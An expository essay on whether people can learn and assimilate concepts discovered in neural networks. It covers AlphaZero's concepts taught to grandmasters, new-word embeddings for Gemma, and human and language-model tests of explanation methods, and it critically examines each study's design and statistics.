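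Like a CAV, a concept in this study is a direction *v* in the activations of one layer, but Schut and colleagues derived it from AlphaZero's own choices instead of labelled examples. In any position, the search produces one preferred line of play and several inferior ones. If the program prefers a line because it increases some concept, the activations along that line should point further in the concept's direction. The method therefore looks for

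the *v* with the smallest ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ stands for the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, *z*ₜ⁻ for those of an inferior line, and ‖*v*‖₁ for the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries. Keeping this sum small favours directions that involve few activations. If the preferred line avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

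Suppose a layer has two units, with activations (3, 2) and then (4, 1) along the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 2) along an inferior one. Along the preferred line, the first unit is higher by 2 at both steps, while the second is higher at the first step and lower at the next, so *v* should use only the first unit. As printed, the formula also allows *v* = (0, 0), which satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible sum. A program has to rule this out, for example by requiring a difference of at least 1, which gives *v* = (0.5, 0).

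The positions came from 1,308 games that AlphaZero played from a wide range of openings, according to Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025). Schut compared two versions of the program from late in its training, one somewhat stronger than the other, and kept 3,974 positions where they disagreed about the best move and the choice mattered. The method then searched for a concept in each position.

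Many of the resulting directions represented known concepts or applied to only one position, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. This "student" was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions to copy the final version's move probabilities, then tested it on the rest. In the examples they show, the student improved much more with this training than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through the small set of concept positions brought it to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of ordinary training. The first filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

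The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues collected the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in each collection. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 concepts would pass both filters.

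A concept that passes the novelty filter isn't necessarily new to people. The filter compares how the network represents two sets of games, and a player may know an idea without having had reason to use it in those games. In one of the paper's main examples, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move before retreating, because the advanced pawn will later make a queen sacrifice work. Strong players know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen. Schut and colleagues think the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines such ideas and when it applies them. If so, the players needed to learn when to apply concepts they already had.

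### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, were among the best chess players in the world. Schut and colleagues chose players at this level because of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. Concepts just beyond human chess knowledge seemed most likely to fall in this zone for players who already had most of that knowledge.

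Each grandmaster received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts and tried to find the best moves. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and its calculations. Finally, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them, or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

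| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The paper lists the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16 but not 7 out of 15.

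All four grandmasters improved, but a control group might have improved too, because a player who has seen a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may start looking for stranger moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas. They controlled for a similar effect in the student network by also training it on random positions. The equivalent for people would be a second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then took the same final test.

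Chance is also hard to rule out. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random, which prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but with only four puzzles per concept, chance could still affect the results considerably. They report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. If scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, and the changes were whole numbers of puzzles averaging 0.85, the standard error must be at least 0.3. The gain might still be significant with an error of that size, but the directions of the changes alone are weaker evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would go the same way about 11% of the time.

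The study therefore shows that elite players can agree with AlphaZero more often after studying a few of its solutions. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The study can't show how much of the gain came from learning particular concepts, and it provides little evidence about how weaker players would do.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, includes comments from the players. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first phase but failed on the same concept in the last. AlphaZero advanced a pawn to gain space, but the player rejected this move because the opponent could reply with a rook move and keep extra material. AlphaZero calculated past that reply and evaluated the rook as misplaced. The player seems to have given material more weight than AlphaZero did, and four examples had not changed that.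 Learning this concept might require something like Piaget's accommodation, since the player would have to revise a principle that usually works.

In other cases, grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose another. Schut and colleagues suggest that these players may have learned the concept but relied on more familiar strategies. The players had taken in enough to consider the move, but their answers are scored as if they had learned nothing.

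### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples partly because nobody could describe the concepts exactly. Schut and colleagues describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". They warn that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like an old one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words instead, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts they want to convey to machines.

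They expect a good new word to have a useful level of detail, because people won't use one that is too specific and learn little from one that is too general. A new word also makes readers less likely to assume they already understand the concept. In 2017, researchers found a unit in a language model that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". An unfamiliar name would have reminded readers that the concept the unit represents probably differs from the human concept of sentiment.

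One objection is that a long enough description in existing words can express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but reply that long descriptions are hard to use and combine. Once people have the word "house", they can form "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good argument for naming a concept someone already has, but, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, a name doesn't teach the concept. They add that a new word works only for concepts the learner can grasp.

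The researchers demonstrate this by adding a word to the language model Gemma. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers create an embedding for the new word, put the word into prompts, and adjust only those numbers until the model tends to give the responses they want. Because nothing else in the model changes, it behaves as before whenever the word is absent.

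Two of the three words convey human concepts to Gemma. One makes it follow length instructions, which it had failed to do for the long responses in the test. The other makes its responses more varied. When the researchers asked Gemma to guess a secret number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, and 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance, or 1 − (8/9)¹⁰. With the new word, Gemma's guesses were much more varied and included the right number far more often.

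The third word is meant to convey a machine concept to people, namely what Gemma treats as a good response. The researchers had Gemma score its own responses and trained the word on pairs of high- and low-scoring ones. When asked for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe, with the new word in place of "good", Gemma gave an effusive recipe. When asked for an "extremely not good" one, it refused to give a recipe. Over 50 responses of each kind, Gemma's average scores were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, so the word affects the model roughly as intended. The demonstration provides no evidence that people can learn from the word what Gemma counts as good, because no one tested this.

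In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, and asked the model, Gemma, what the words meant. To check an answer, they put the description into a prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the behaviour in the training examples. Descriptions that another model compiled from Gemma's answers closed 83%, and the best single-word synonyms closed 39%.

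Some of the synonyms would mislead a person. Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for a word that led to one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With the same request, the median for Gemini, another Google model, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Their test measures whether a description works on a model, and "lack" passes even though few people would guess what it means.

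### Whether people could learn every machine concept

People might be unable to understand some machine concepts, however well someone explains them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts. Under the strong version of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, people can understand everything that is important for a machine's behaviour. Under the weak version, they can understand most of it. Both versions apply to machines that contain explanatory knowledge and belong to some "explanatory complexity class", which the paper doesn't define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no arguments for this conjecture, but their discussion suggests what would have to be true for it to hold.

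First, the machine's behaviour must come from regularities that an explanation can capture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks generalize by exploiting structure in their training data, and that people can describe this structure more briefly than they could describe the data itself. This is plausible for a network that generalizes well. But they acknowledge that networks may also memorize some answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics, and a memorized answer offers no general concept to teach.

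People must also be capable of understanding any such regularity. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that some intelligences can similarly understand any other intelligence in the same class. But a person with enough paper could simulate a network without understanding it. At one multiplication per second, they would need about 32 years to process a single input with a network that uses each of its billion weights once. They would then know the output but might have learned none of the network's concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to others to define the complexity classes and prove the conjecture. Without a definition, anyone could excuse a failure to understand a machine by saying that the machine belonged to a higher class, so no evidence could count against the strong version.

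The principle implies that the right explanation exists, but someone must find it before the person who needs it can use it. Schut and colleagues found it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common, even with full access to AlphaZero.

The last condition is that people have "sufficient time", which the strong version grants along with concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools. This is reasonable for a claim about what is possible in principle, but it removes most of the differences that a measure of learnability needs to capture. If everyone could learn every concept eventually, learnability would be the same for the patient and the pharmacologist, and for a concept that takes a minute and one that takes 30 years. Someone who has to decide about a treatment today needs to know whether they can learn the concept today. Tools raise a similar problem, because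 a person who can use a concept only while a program keeps track of it may not be able to check the program.

The AlphaZero study offers only limited support for the weak version, because its 13 concepts came from the small fraction that passed both filters and its learners were four of the strongest players alive. The rejected concepts also don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is alien, since many were familiar or too specific to teach.

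Ayonrinde and Jaburi may also overstate how much depends on the principle when they argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. Their claim may hold for the complete causal explanations they have in mind, but people could still learn true consequences of a machine concept that they never grasp, as Abraham did with his diagnosis.

### What a learnability score should count

A score has to separate the effect of teaching from what people would have managed anyway. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) does this with two groups. One studies examples of a task, the other studies a machine's explanation, and both then answer new cases. The effect of the explanation is

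*E*ₑₓ = *τ*ₑₓ − *τ*ₕ

where *τ*ₑₓ is the average performance of the group with the explanation and *τ*ₕ that of the group without it. If the groups got 75% and 55% right, the effect would be 20 percentage points. An effect above zero isn't guaranteed. As the paper's full title reports, explanations that language models generated did not suffice to teach people an active learning strategy.

The effect also depends on how much teaching people get. Suppose everyone starts at 50%. Four examples of concept A raise their performance to 80%, but further examples don't help. Four examples of concept B raise it only to 60%, but twenty raise it to 95%. A looks more learnable after four examples, but B does after twenty. A score could measure either the performance people reach after a set amount of teaching or the amount of teaching they need to reach a set performance. If they had to reach 90%, no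 number of examples of A would be enough.

Counting examples can miss most of the effort of learning a concept. The grandmasters saw only four examples of each concept, but the puzzles were so hard that Schut and colleagues expected them to spend considerable time on each. The grandmasters also had years of chess experience. A beginner might need thousands of hours of chess before the same four examples helped, so any report of learning time in minutes should include what the learner knew at the start.

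Someone who learns a concept may forget it. The chess study had no later test, so it can't show whether the players remembered the concepts a month afterwards. Forgetting matters less to a patient who needs an explanation for one decision than to a doctor who will see the network's output every day.

Another test is transfer, which means using a concept beyond the examples used to teach it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that the model teach people a machine concept with examples and quizzes, then ask them to predict whether it applies to new cases. The grandmasters had a harder task because they had to choose a move, but they knew that each puzzle had something to find, which players aren't told in a real game. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets a higher standard for scientific concepts, which should enable scientists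 to solve problems or design experiments that they couldn't before.

Measuring all this with people is slow, and using a network would be much faster if its learning predicted theirs. Schut and colleagues relied on that assumption when they used a student network to choose concepts for the grandmasters, although they warned that teaching a network may be inherently different from teaching people. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, so it may have quickly learned concepts that its activations already came close to representing. It also didn't have to overcome principles about king safety or material learned from human teachers.

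The experiment can't settle the question, because the student network had learned all 13 concepts that players were taught, though players did better on some than on others. Researchers could find out by teaching people concepts from the whole range, including ones the network failed to learn, and comparing the results with the network's. There is some reason to expect mismatches in both directions. "Lack" carried over from one language model to another but would puzzle most people, while the networks that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested had trouble with everyday objects that most people recognize easily.

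## Testing assimilability with people and with language models

Researchers have to infer whether an engineer has assimilated the concept "microaneurysm" from what the engineer says or does after reading an explanation of the retina network. They therefore first need to decide what someone who has assimilated the concept should be able to do.

### What a reader should be able to do afterwards

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two outcomes of a successful explanation. Comprehension is knowing that something is the case, and enabledness is knowing how to do or decide something. Both range from shallow to deep. In one example, a short program prints a song about 99 bottles by repeating the same lines and lowering a counter by one each time. Someone with shallow comprehension knows that the lines repeat as long as the counter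 is above zero, while someone with deep comprehension also notices that the program will eventually print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, but correcting that grammatical error takes deep enabledness.

People can be better at doing something than at knowing about it, or the reverse. Native English speakers know when to use "I am reading" instead of "I read", but many couldn't explain the rule. Someone else may know all about spinning wheels and fibres and still be bad at spinning yarn. Buschmeier and colleagues think extreme mismatches are rare, because each kind of understanding helps the other develop. They also point out that comprehension can only be observed through abilities, so even a test of what someone knows has to give them something to do, such as summarizing the explanation.

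*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) describes understanding entirely in terms of abilities, which it sorts into six groups. Its example is a system that ranks job applicants. The last column of the table applies the same abilities to the retina network.

| Ability | With the hiring system | With the retina network |
|---|---|---|
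| Recognizing | Knowing that the "10" next to a name is a rank | Picking out the microaneurysms in a new photograph |
| Assessing | Judging whether a rejection was unfair | Judging whether a sign should count towards grade 1 |
| Predicting | Estimating how the system will rank an applicant | Estimating which grade the network will give a new photograph |
| Intervening | Changing an application to improve its rank | Changing the network so that it gives one sign less weight |
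| Explaining | Describing how an applicant's features led to the rank | Describing why the network graded a mild case as moderate |
| Designing | Specifying a system that ranks applicants fairly | Specifying a system that grades photographs by suitable signs |

The abilities lower in the table tend to be more demanding, but people don't always acquire them in this order. An engineer might be able to explain how the network reached a grade but not assess whether the grade was appropriate. The doctor who objected to the network's use of one sign could assess it, but probably couldn't have changed the network herself.

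Which abilities to test depends on what the explanation is for. A patient who wants to know whether to question a diagnosis needs to assess it, but not design anything. Speith and colleagues note that in most studies researchers take recognizing for granted, because they choose participants who already know the explanation's format or prepare them beforehand. This leaves out an important part of assimilability, since recognizing is where the engineer first gets stuck on "HMA".

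As with learnability, a test needs new cases and a comparison group that doesn't see the explanation. Buschmeier and colleagues suggest using tasks similar to those in the explanation to test for shallow enabledness, and modified tasks to test whether people can apply their knowledge flexibly. The questions also have to be about the model, because a doctor who correctly sees no disease in a photograph may still not know that the network will detect disease there.

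### What people report and what they can do

Buschmeier and colleagues expect people's reports of their own understanding to differ from their actual understanding, especially for comprehension, although asking for such reports would be easier than testing. They mention research in which supervisors could sometimes tell that dental students had not understood a procedure, whatever the students claimed, from the way the students moved to look into a patient's mouth.

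In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (CVPR 2025), Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues collected both reports and answers for the same concepts. Their method, HU-MCD, finds concepts in image networks by cutting pictures into regions, such as a wheel or a hand, with an existing program and grouping the regions that produce similar activations in the network. Ten typical regions illustrate each concept.

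An online study with 41 people compared HU-MCD with two earlier methods, ACE and MCD. Each person saw 15 pictures, five for each method, and each picture had one region highlighted. They chose which of five concepts the region belonged to, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also marked the concepts they recognized and described each in one or two words. The last column counts a recognized concept only if the person described it differently from the others in the same question.

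| Method | Regions matched correctly | Concepts recognized | Recognized and described uniquely |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

People said they recognized half of MCD's concepts but matched less than a third of the regions. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute this to MCD's concepts being similar within a class. For example, a person could recognize two groups of regions as zebra stripes but not know which group a new patch of stripes belongs to. If the researchers had asked only whether people recognized the concepts, MCD would have looked at least as good as ACE.

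The results also suggest that assimilability can vary while faithfulness stays about the same. HU-MCD and MCD had fairly similar probability errors in Kumar and Ahuja's tests, but people matched more than twice as many regions with HU-MCD as with MCD. The two studies used different set-ups, so this comparison is only rough.

The matching task mostly tests whether people can recognize a concept, because participants didn't have to predict what the network would do. One of HU-MCD's concepts for the class "tailed frog" consists of human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs in photographs. A participant could match one hand to the others without realizing that a hand might make the network more likely to classify an image as a tailed frog. The researchers also excluded anyone who matched fewer than 20% of the regions. This removes careless participants, but it could also remove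 people who tried and couldn't make sense of the concepts, so the average scores may overstate how well ordinary readers would do.

People can also underestimate how much an explanation helps them. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which 24 people worked with two text classifiers, one that judged whether beer reviews were positive and one that sorted news articles by topic. People first classified each text without help. They then saw an explanation from one of four methods, including the paper's own method, ECO-Concept. After seeing it, they predicted the classifier's output and rated their confidence.

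| Explanation | Beer: correct | Beer: confidence | News: correct | News: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

People were more accurate with an explanation than without one in all eight comparisons, but less confident in six of them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the other methods' explanations were often confusing, while their own method, ECO-Concept, increased people's trust. But on the beer reviews, confidence was slightly lower with ECO-Concept too. The differences between methods are also small. With 20 reviews and three people answering each question, ECO-Concept's lead over Cockatiel on beer is one answer in 60.

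It is unclear how much of the gain came from understanding. The explanations included each concept's contribution to the choice between classes, and they stayed on the screen while people made their predictions. A person could get the right answer by comparing these contributions, without understanding the concepts. Everyone also saw the texts without an explanation first, so they had more time to think about their second answer.

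### Predicting the model without the explanation

A test of simulatability can avoid both problems by removing the explanation before participants make their predictions and by assigning different participants to different conditions. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) designed such a test in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They call each participant a meta-predictor, because the participant predicts the output of a model that is itself a predictor. In the training phase, participants study pictures with the model's predictions and explanations of those predictions. In the test phase, they see only new pictures and say what the model will predict.

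The usefulness of an explanation method after *K* training pictures is

Utility-*K* = *P*(*ψ*⁽ᴷ⁾(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / *P*(*ψ*⁽⁰⁾(*x*) = *f*(*x*))

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction for a new picture *x*, and *ψ*⁽ᴷ⁾(*x*) is the answer of a person who trained with explanations. *ψ*⁽⁰⁾(*x*) is the answer of a person who saw the same training pictures and predictions without explanations. For example, if 77.6% of the first group's answers match the model and 55.7% of the second group's do, the ratio is 1.39. A ratio of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so a person's correct answer counts only if the model gave the same answer.

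Colin and colleagues tried this with three tasks:

- a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by their background, because its training pictures were biased
- a network that distinguished the leaves of two plant families, which people can't tell apart by shape alone
- a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes

For the two animal tasks, the network was wrong about half of the pictures, so knowing the animals was not enough to predict it.

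They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 723 passed the screening, or about 30 for each condition. Each person completed three rounds of five training pictures and seven test pictures. Participants could look back at the training pictures during the test, so that their scores would not depend on memory. The explanations were maps from six methods that mark regions important for a prediction. To check whether any map would make people pay closer attention, a control group saw maps of whatever stood out visually in the picture, which had nothing to do with the network. The table gives the combined scores for all three rounds, with an asterisk where a method was significantly better than no explanation.

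| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM was by far the most useful method for huskies and wolves, but its effect on the leaves was not significant. Saliency did little for huskies and wolves but was among the best methods for the leaves. None of the maps helped with the foxes, so usefulness depends on the task as well as the method. Colin and colleagues take the control group's results as a sign that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but on the leaves that group did slightly better than people without maps.

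They also compared usefulness with faithfulness, which they measured by removing the pixels that a map marked as most important and recording how far the network's score fell. The relation was weak and possibly negative. This evidence is limited, because there were six methods and only two tasks where any of them helped, but it doesn't support the idea that a more faithful map is more useful to people.

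### Separating unfaithful explanations from unassimilable ones

The low simulatability scores for the foxes could mean that the maps misrepresented the network, or that they were accurate but people couldn't use them. Colin and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the three tasks. The fox maps were not noticeably less faithful or more complex than those for the other two tasks, with complexity measured by how well a standard image format could compress the maps.

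Their preferred explanation is that the maps show people where to look without showing which feature matters there. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the network might be responding to their size, shape or colour. To test this, they used a program that approximates human judgements of similarity to compare the highlighted regions of the two classes in each task. The maps helped less when the regions were more alike, and the regions in the fox task were very alike. This fits their explanation, but the three tasks also differed in other ways.

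What people learn from a highlighted ear also depends on what they already know. A zoologist who knows how the two species' ears differ might see at once what the network could be using. Colin and colleagues recruited all their participants from the same online marketplace, and they acknowledge that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert in machine learning. We therefore can't tell from their data whether better-informed people would have understood the same maps.

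To find out, researchers could show the same maps to zoologists and to laypeople, with a control group of each that sees no maps. Suppose the results were as follows.

| Readers | Correct without maps | Correct with maps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoologists | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Laypeople | 55% | 57% | 2 points |

If the researchers had assigned the maps at random, they could attribute the zoologists' gain to the maps. The maps would then have to contain usable information about the network, so the laypeople's poor result could not be due only to unfaithful maps. The estimate of how much the reader matters is the difference between the two gains:

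(80 − 60) − (57 − 55) = 18 points

Gains in percentage points are easier to compare here than the ratios Colin and colleagues used. A group that starts at 80% can reach a ratio of at most 1.25, while a group that starts at 50% can reach 2. With ratios, experts might seem to benefit less from an explanation just because they were better at predicting the network to begin with. Choosing pictures so that the network gets half of them wrong, as Colin and colleagues did, would help keep the groups' starting points close.

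Zoologists differ from laypeople in many ways besides what they know about ears, such as how patiently they study pictures of foxes. A stronger experiment would recruit only laypeople and teach a random half of them how the ears of the two species differ, while the other half spent the same amount of time on an unrelated lesson. Some people from each half would then see the maps and the rest would not. If the maps helped only those who had learned about ears, the others probably couldn't use the maps because they lacked the concept. The groups without maps are necessary because the lesson alone might make people better at predicting the network.

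If the maps helped neither zoologists nor laypeople, researchers still wouldn't know whether the maps were unfaithful or too hard for both groups. They could then repeat the test with a network built to follow a known rule, such as classifying foxes by ear size alone. Because they knew the rule, they could write an explanation that was certain to be faithful, and any remaining difficulty would lie in taking it in or applying it.

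A gain doesn't guarantee that the explanation is fully faithful, either. If a network recognizes wolves by the snow on the ground and someone explains that it looks for bare trees in winter, people will often predict its answers correctly because snow and bare trees tend to occur together. To expose the mistake, the test would need pictures with snow or bare trees but not both.

### Language models as readers

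Testing several methods on several kinds of reader would take hundreds of people. Colin and colleagues paid $1.40 to each participant, or about $1,600 in total, to test six methods on one kind. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, replaced the people with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and tested 24,560 combinations of classifiers, explanations and instructions for about $7. (An appendix gives the number as 23,360.)

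The classifiers in this study identify a person's occupation from a short biography, the sentiment of a film review or the emotion in a tweet. GPT-4o-mini first reads a description of the task, in some cases with a list of the concepts that matter for each class. In most versions, it then sees 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with an explanation of each. Finally, it predicts the outputs for 20 new texts without explanations. The classifier gets half of the 40 texts wrong. The simpler of two formats represents each concept by the five words that activate it most strongly.

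Poché and colleagues compared five ways of finding concepts in a classifier's activations. One method beats another if it leads to more accurate predictions in most of the settings they share, and the final ranking counts these wins:

1. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which builds up the activations by adding concepts and never subtracting them
2. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis, in joint second place
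4. Individual activations, used as if each were a concept
5. No explanation
6. Principal component analysis
7. Singular value decomposition

The two lowest-ranked methods pack as much information as possible into the fewest concepts, and GPT-4o-mini did worse with them than with no explanation. The ranking shows which method usually did better, but not by how much. When the researchers repeated a subset of the experiment with two Gemini models, NMF came first again and the rest of the order barely changed.

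Agreement among three language models doesn't show that people would produce the same ranking. Poché and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models' results correlated with people's, but they did not test any people and say there is no proof the rankings would be similar. One reason for doubt is that in their study, methods that scored higher on faithfulness tended to be more useful to the language model, whereas Colin and colleagues found this relation to be weak or even negative for people. The two studies used different explanations and different measures of faithfulness, so the contrast may have nothing to do with the readers. Finding out would require giving people and language models the same test.

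A language model's prior knowledge can also affect the test. When the classes had their real names, such as "surgeon", explanations made no clear difference to GPT-4o-mini's predictions. Poché and colleagues suggest that the model ignored the concepts because it could predict someone's occupation from the biography alone. When they replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly helped. People who know what a surgeon is might also ignore the concepts. But hiding the names makes the language model resemble someone who doesn't know what the classes are, and most people who read an explanation do know.

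### Scoring a concept by whether words can describe it

Sun and colleagues use language models while the classifier is still learning its concepts. Their method, ECO-Concept, gives each word in a text a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, based on how strongly the word activates that concept. A language model receives ten texts with these numbers and summarizes the concept in ten words or fewer. Using only this summary, a second language model marks the words in new texts that seem to belong to the concept. If the summary captures the concept, the marks should match the classifier's numbers for those texts.

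For one concept and one text, the mismatch is

Σ (*A*ₗ − *S*ₗ)²

where *A*ₗ is the classifier's number for the *l*th word and *S*ₗ is the second model's mark. Take the text "The room was spotless", and suppose the classifier's numbers are 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.9. If the summary is "cleanliness", the second model might mark only "spotless", and the mismatch is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If the summary is "parts of a hotel", it might mark only "room", and the mismatch is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. The method gives more weight to important concepts and adjusts the classifier to reduce the mismatch. It therefore changes the classifier so that its concepts become easier to describe, instead of looking for better descriptions of the concepts it already has.

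The classifier was still at least as accurate as ordinary ones on all seven collections of text. A language model found a clear meaning in 60–85% of its concepts, more than for the other methods on six of the seven collections. This result is less impressive because the training had rewarded concepts that language models can describe.

The researchers checked the language models against people by asking 42 participants how far they agreed with the summaries and 21 how far they agreed with the marked words. The averages were all between 4.1 and 4.7 out of 5. But the participants were judging answers a language model had already given. Someone who sees "cleanliness" next to "spotless" is likely to agree, even if they would not have found the common theme themselves. A more informative test would have people write the summaries or mark the words, then compare their work with the language model's.

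In another, more demanding test, participants saw four highlighted texts, three of which illustrated the same concept, and had to find the odd one out. With ECO-Concept they succeeded 70–90% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. ECO-Concept did better than the three other methods on every collection, although its lead on Twitter posts was under two percentage points. This is good evidence that people could perceive many of the concepts.

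The mismatch score measures whether words can convey a concept to a reader with a language model's vocabulary, which is much larger than most people's, so it is a poor guide to whether a particular person would understand the concept. Suppose a language model summarized a concept in the beer reviews as "diacetyl off-flavours". If the second language model knew that diacetyl tastes of butter, it might mark exactly the right words, and the concept would get an excellent score, even though most beer drinkers would have no idea what the summary meant.

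### Whether a language model can play a novice

Telling the language model to answer as a novice would might not solve this problem, because the instruction changes only the text the model receives, not its weights or whatever knowledge they contain. The model might write that it has never heard of microaneurysms and still pick the photograph that contains them. To imitate a novice accurately, it would have to know which mistakes novices make and then make them consistently. Human experts find it difficult even to know which mistakes novices make, as the robotics researchers did when they wrote explanations for lay users.

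None of these studies told a language model to play a novice, but there is indirect evidence that language models have difficulty setting knowledge aside. When given real class names, GPT-4o-mini apparently relied on its prior knowledge of occupations, even though its task was to predict the output of a classifier that was often wrong. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that language models often struggle to suppress strong prior knowledge when the examples they are given contradict it.

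In their own experiment, four models classified pictures and explained their answers in several formats, from ordinary sentences to description logic, a formal language for defining classes. A separate language model rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. One was comprehensibility, which included being accessible to non-expert users, so the model had to judge on their behalf. On this criterion, ordinary sentences scored more than 4.9 for each of the four models. Explanations in description logic scored between 3.4 and 4.3, although they consisted largely of statements about necessary and sufficient conditions in a notation that few non-experts would have seen. The gap in scores may understate how much harder these explanations are for non-experts.

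Three of the researchers rated 192 of the explanations themselves, and the language model judge's ranking agreed well with theirs on six of the nine criteria. But the researchers are experts, so even perfect agreement on comprehensibility would show only that the judge's ranking matches their guesses about what non-experts can follow.

Researchers could check this directly by giving the same questions to real novices and to a language model playing one, then comparing their answers question by question. Matching average scores would not be enough, because both could get 60% right while the language model failed at random and people consistently misread the same term. The model's answers would then not help find the term that an explainer needs to define. Researchers could also withhold information from the model instead of asking the model to ignore it, as Poché and colleagues did when they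 hid the class names. For the retina network, researchers might replace "microaneurysm" with an invented word, though a model trained on enough medical text could still recognize the concept from its description.

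## Whether assimilability can be measured objectively

An engineer's score on a test of whether they have assimilated "microaneurysm" depends as much on the engineer as on the concept. Some researchers doubt that such a score can be objective. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) defines interpretability by a given person's capacity to understand a model. It concludes that the notion is subjective because it is "human-based", and therefore harder to quantify objectively. *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023) argues that we can objectively measure a system's transparency, meaning how accessible its workings are, but not its interpretability or explainability.

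Applied to assimilability, the argument has three premises:

1. Assimilability depends on the explainee.
2. Whatever depends on a subject is subjective.
3. Nobody can objectively measure something subjective.

### Depending on a person and depending on an opinion

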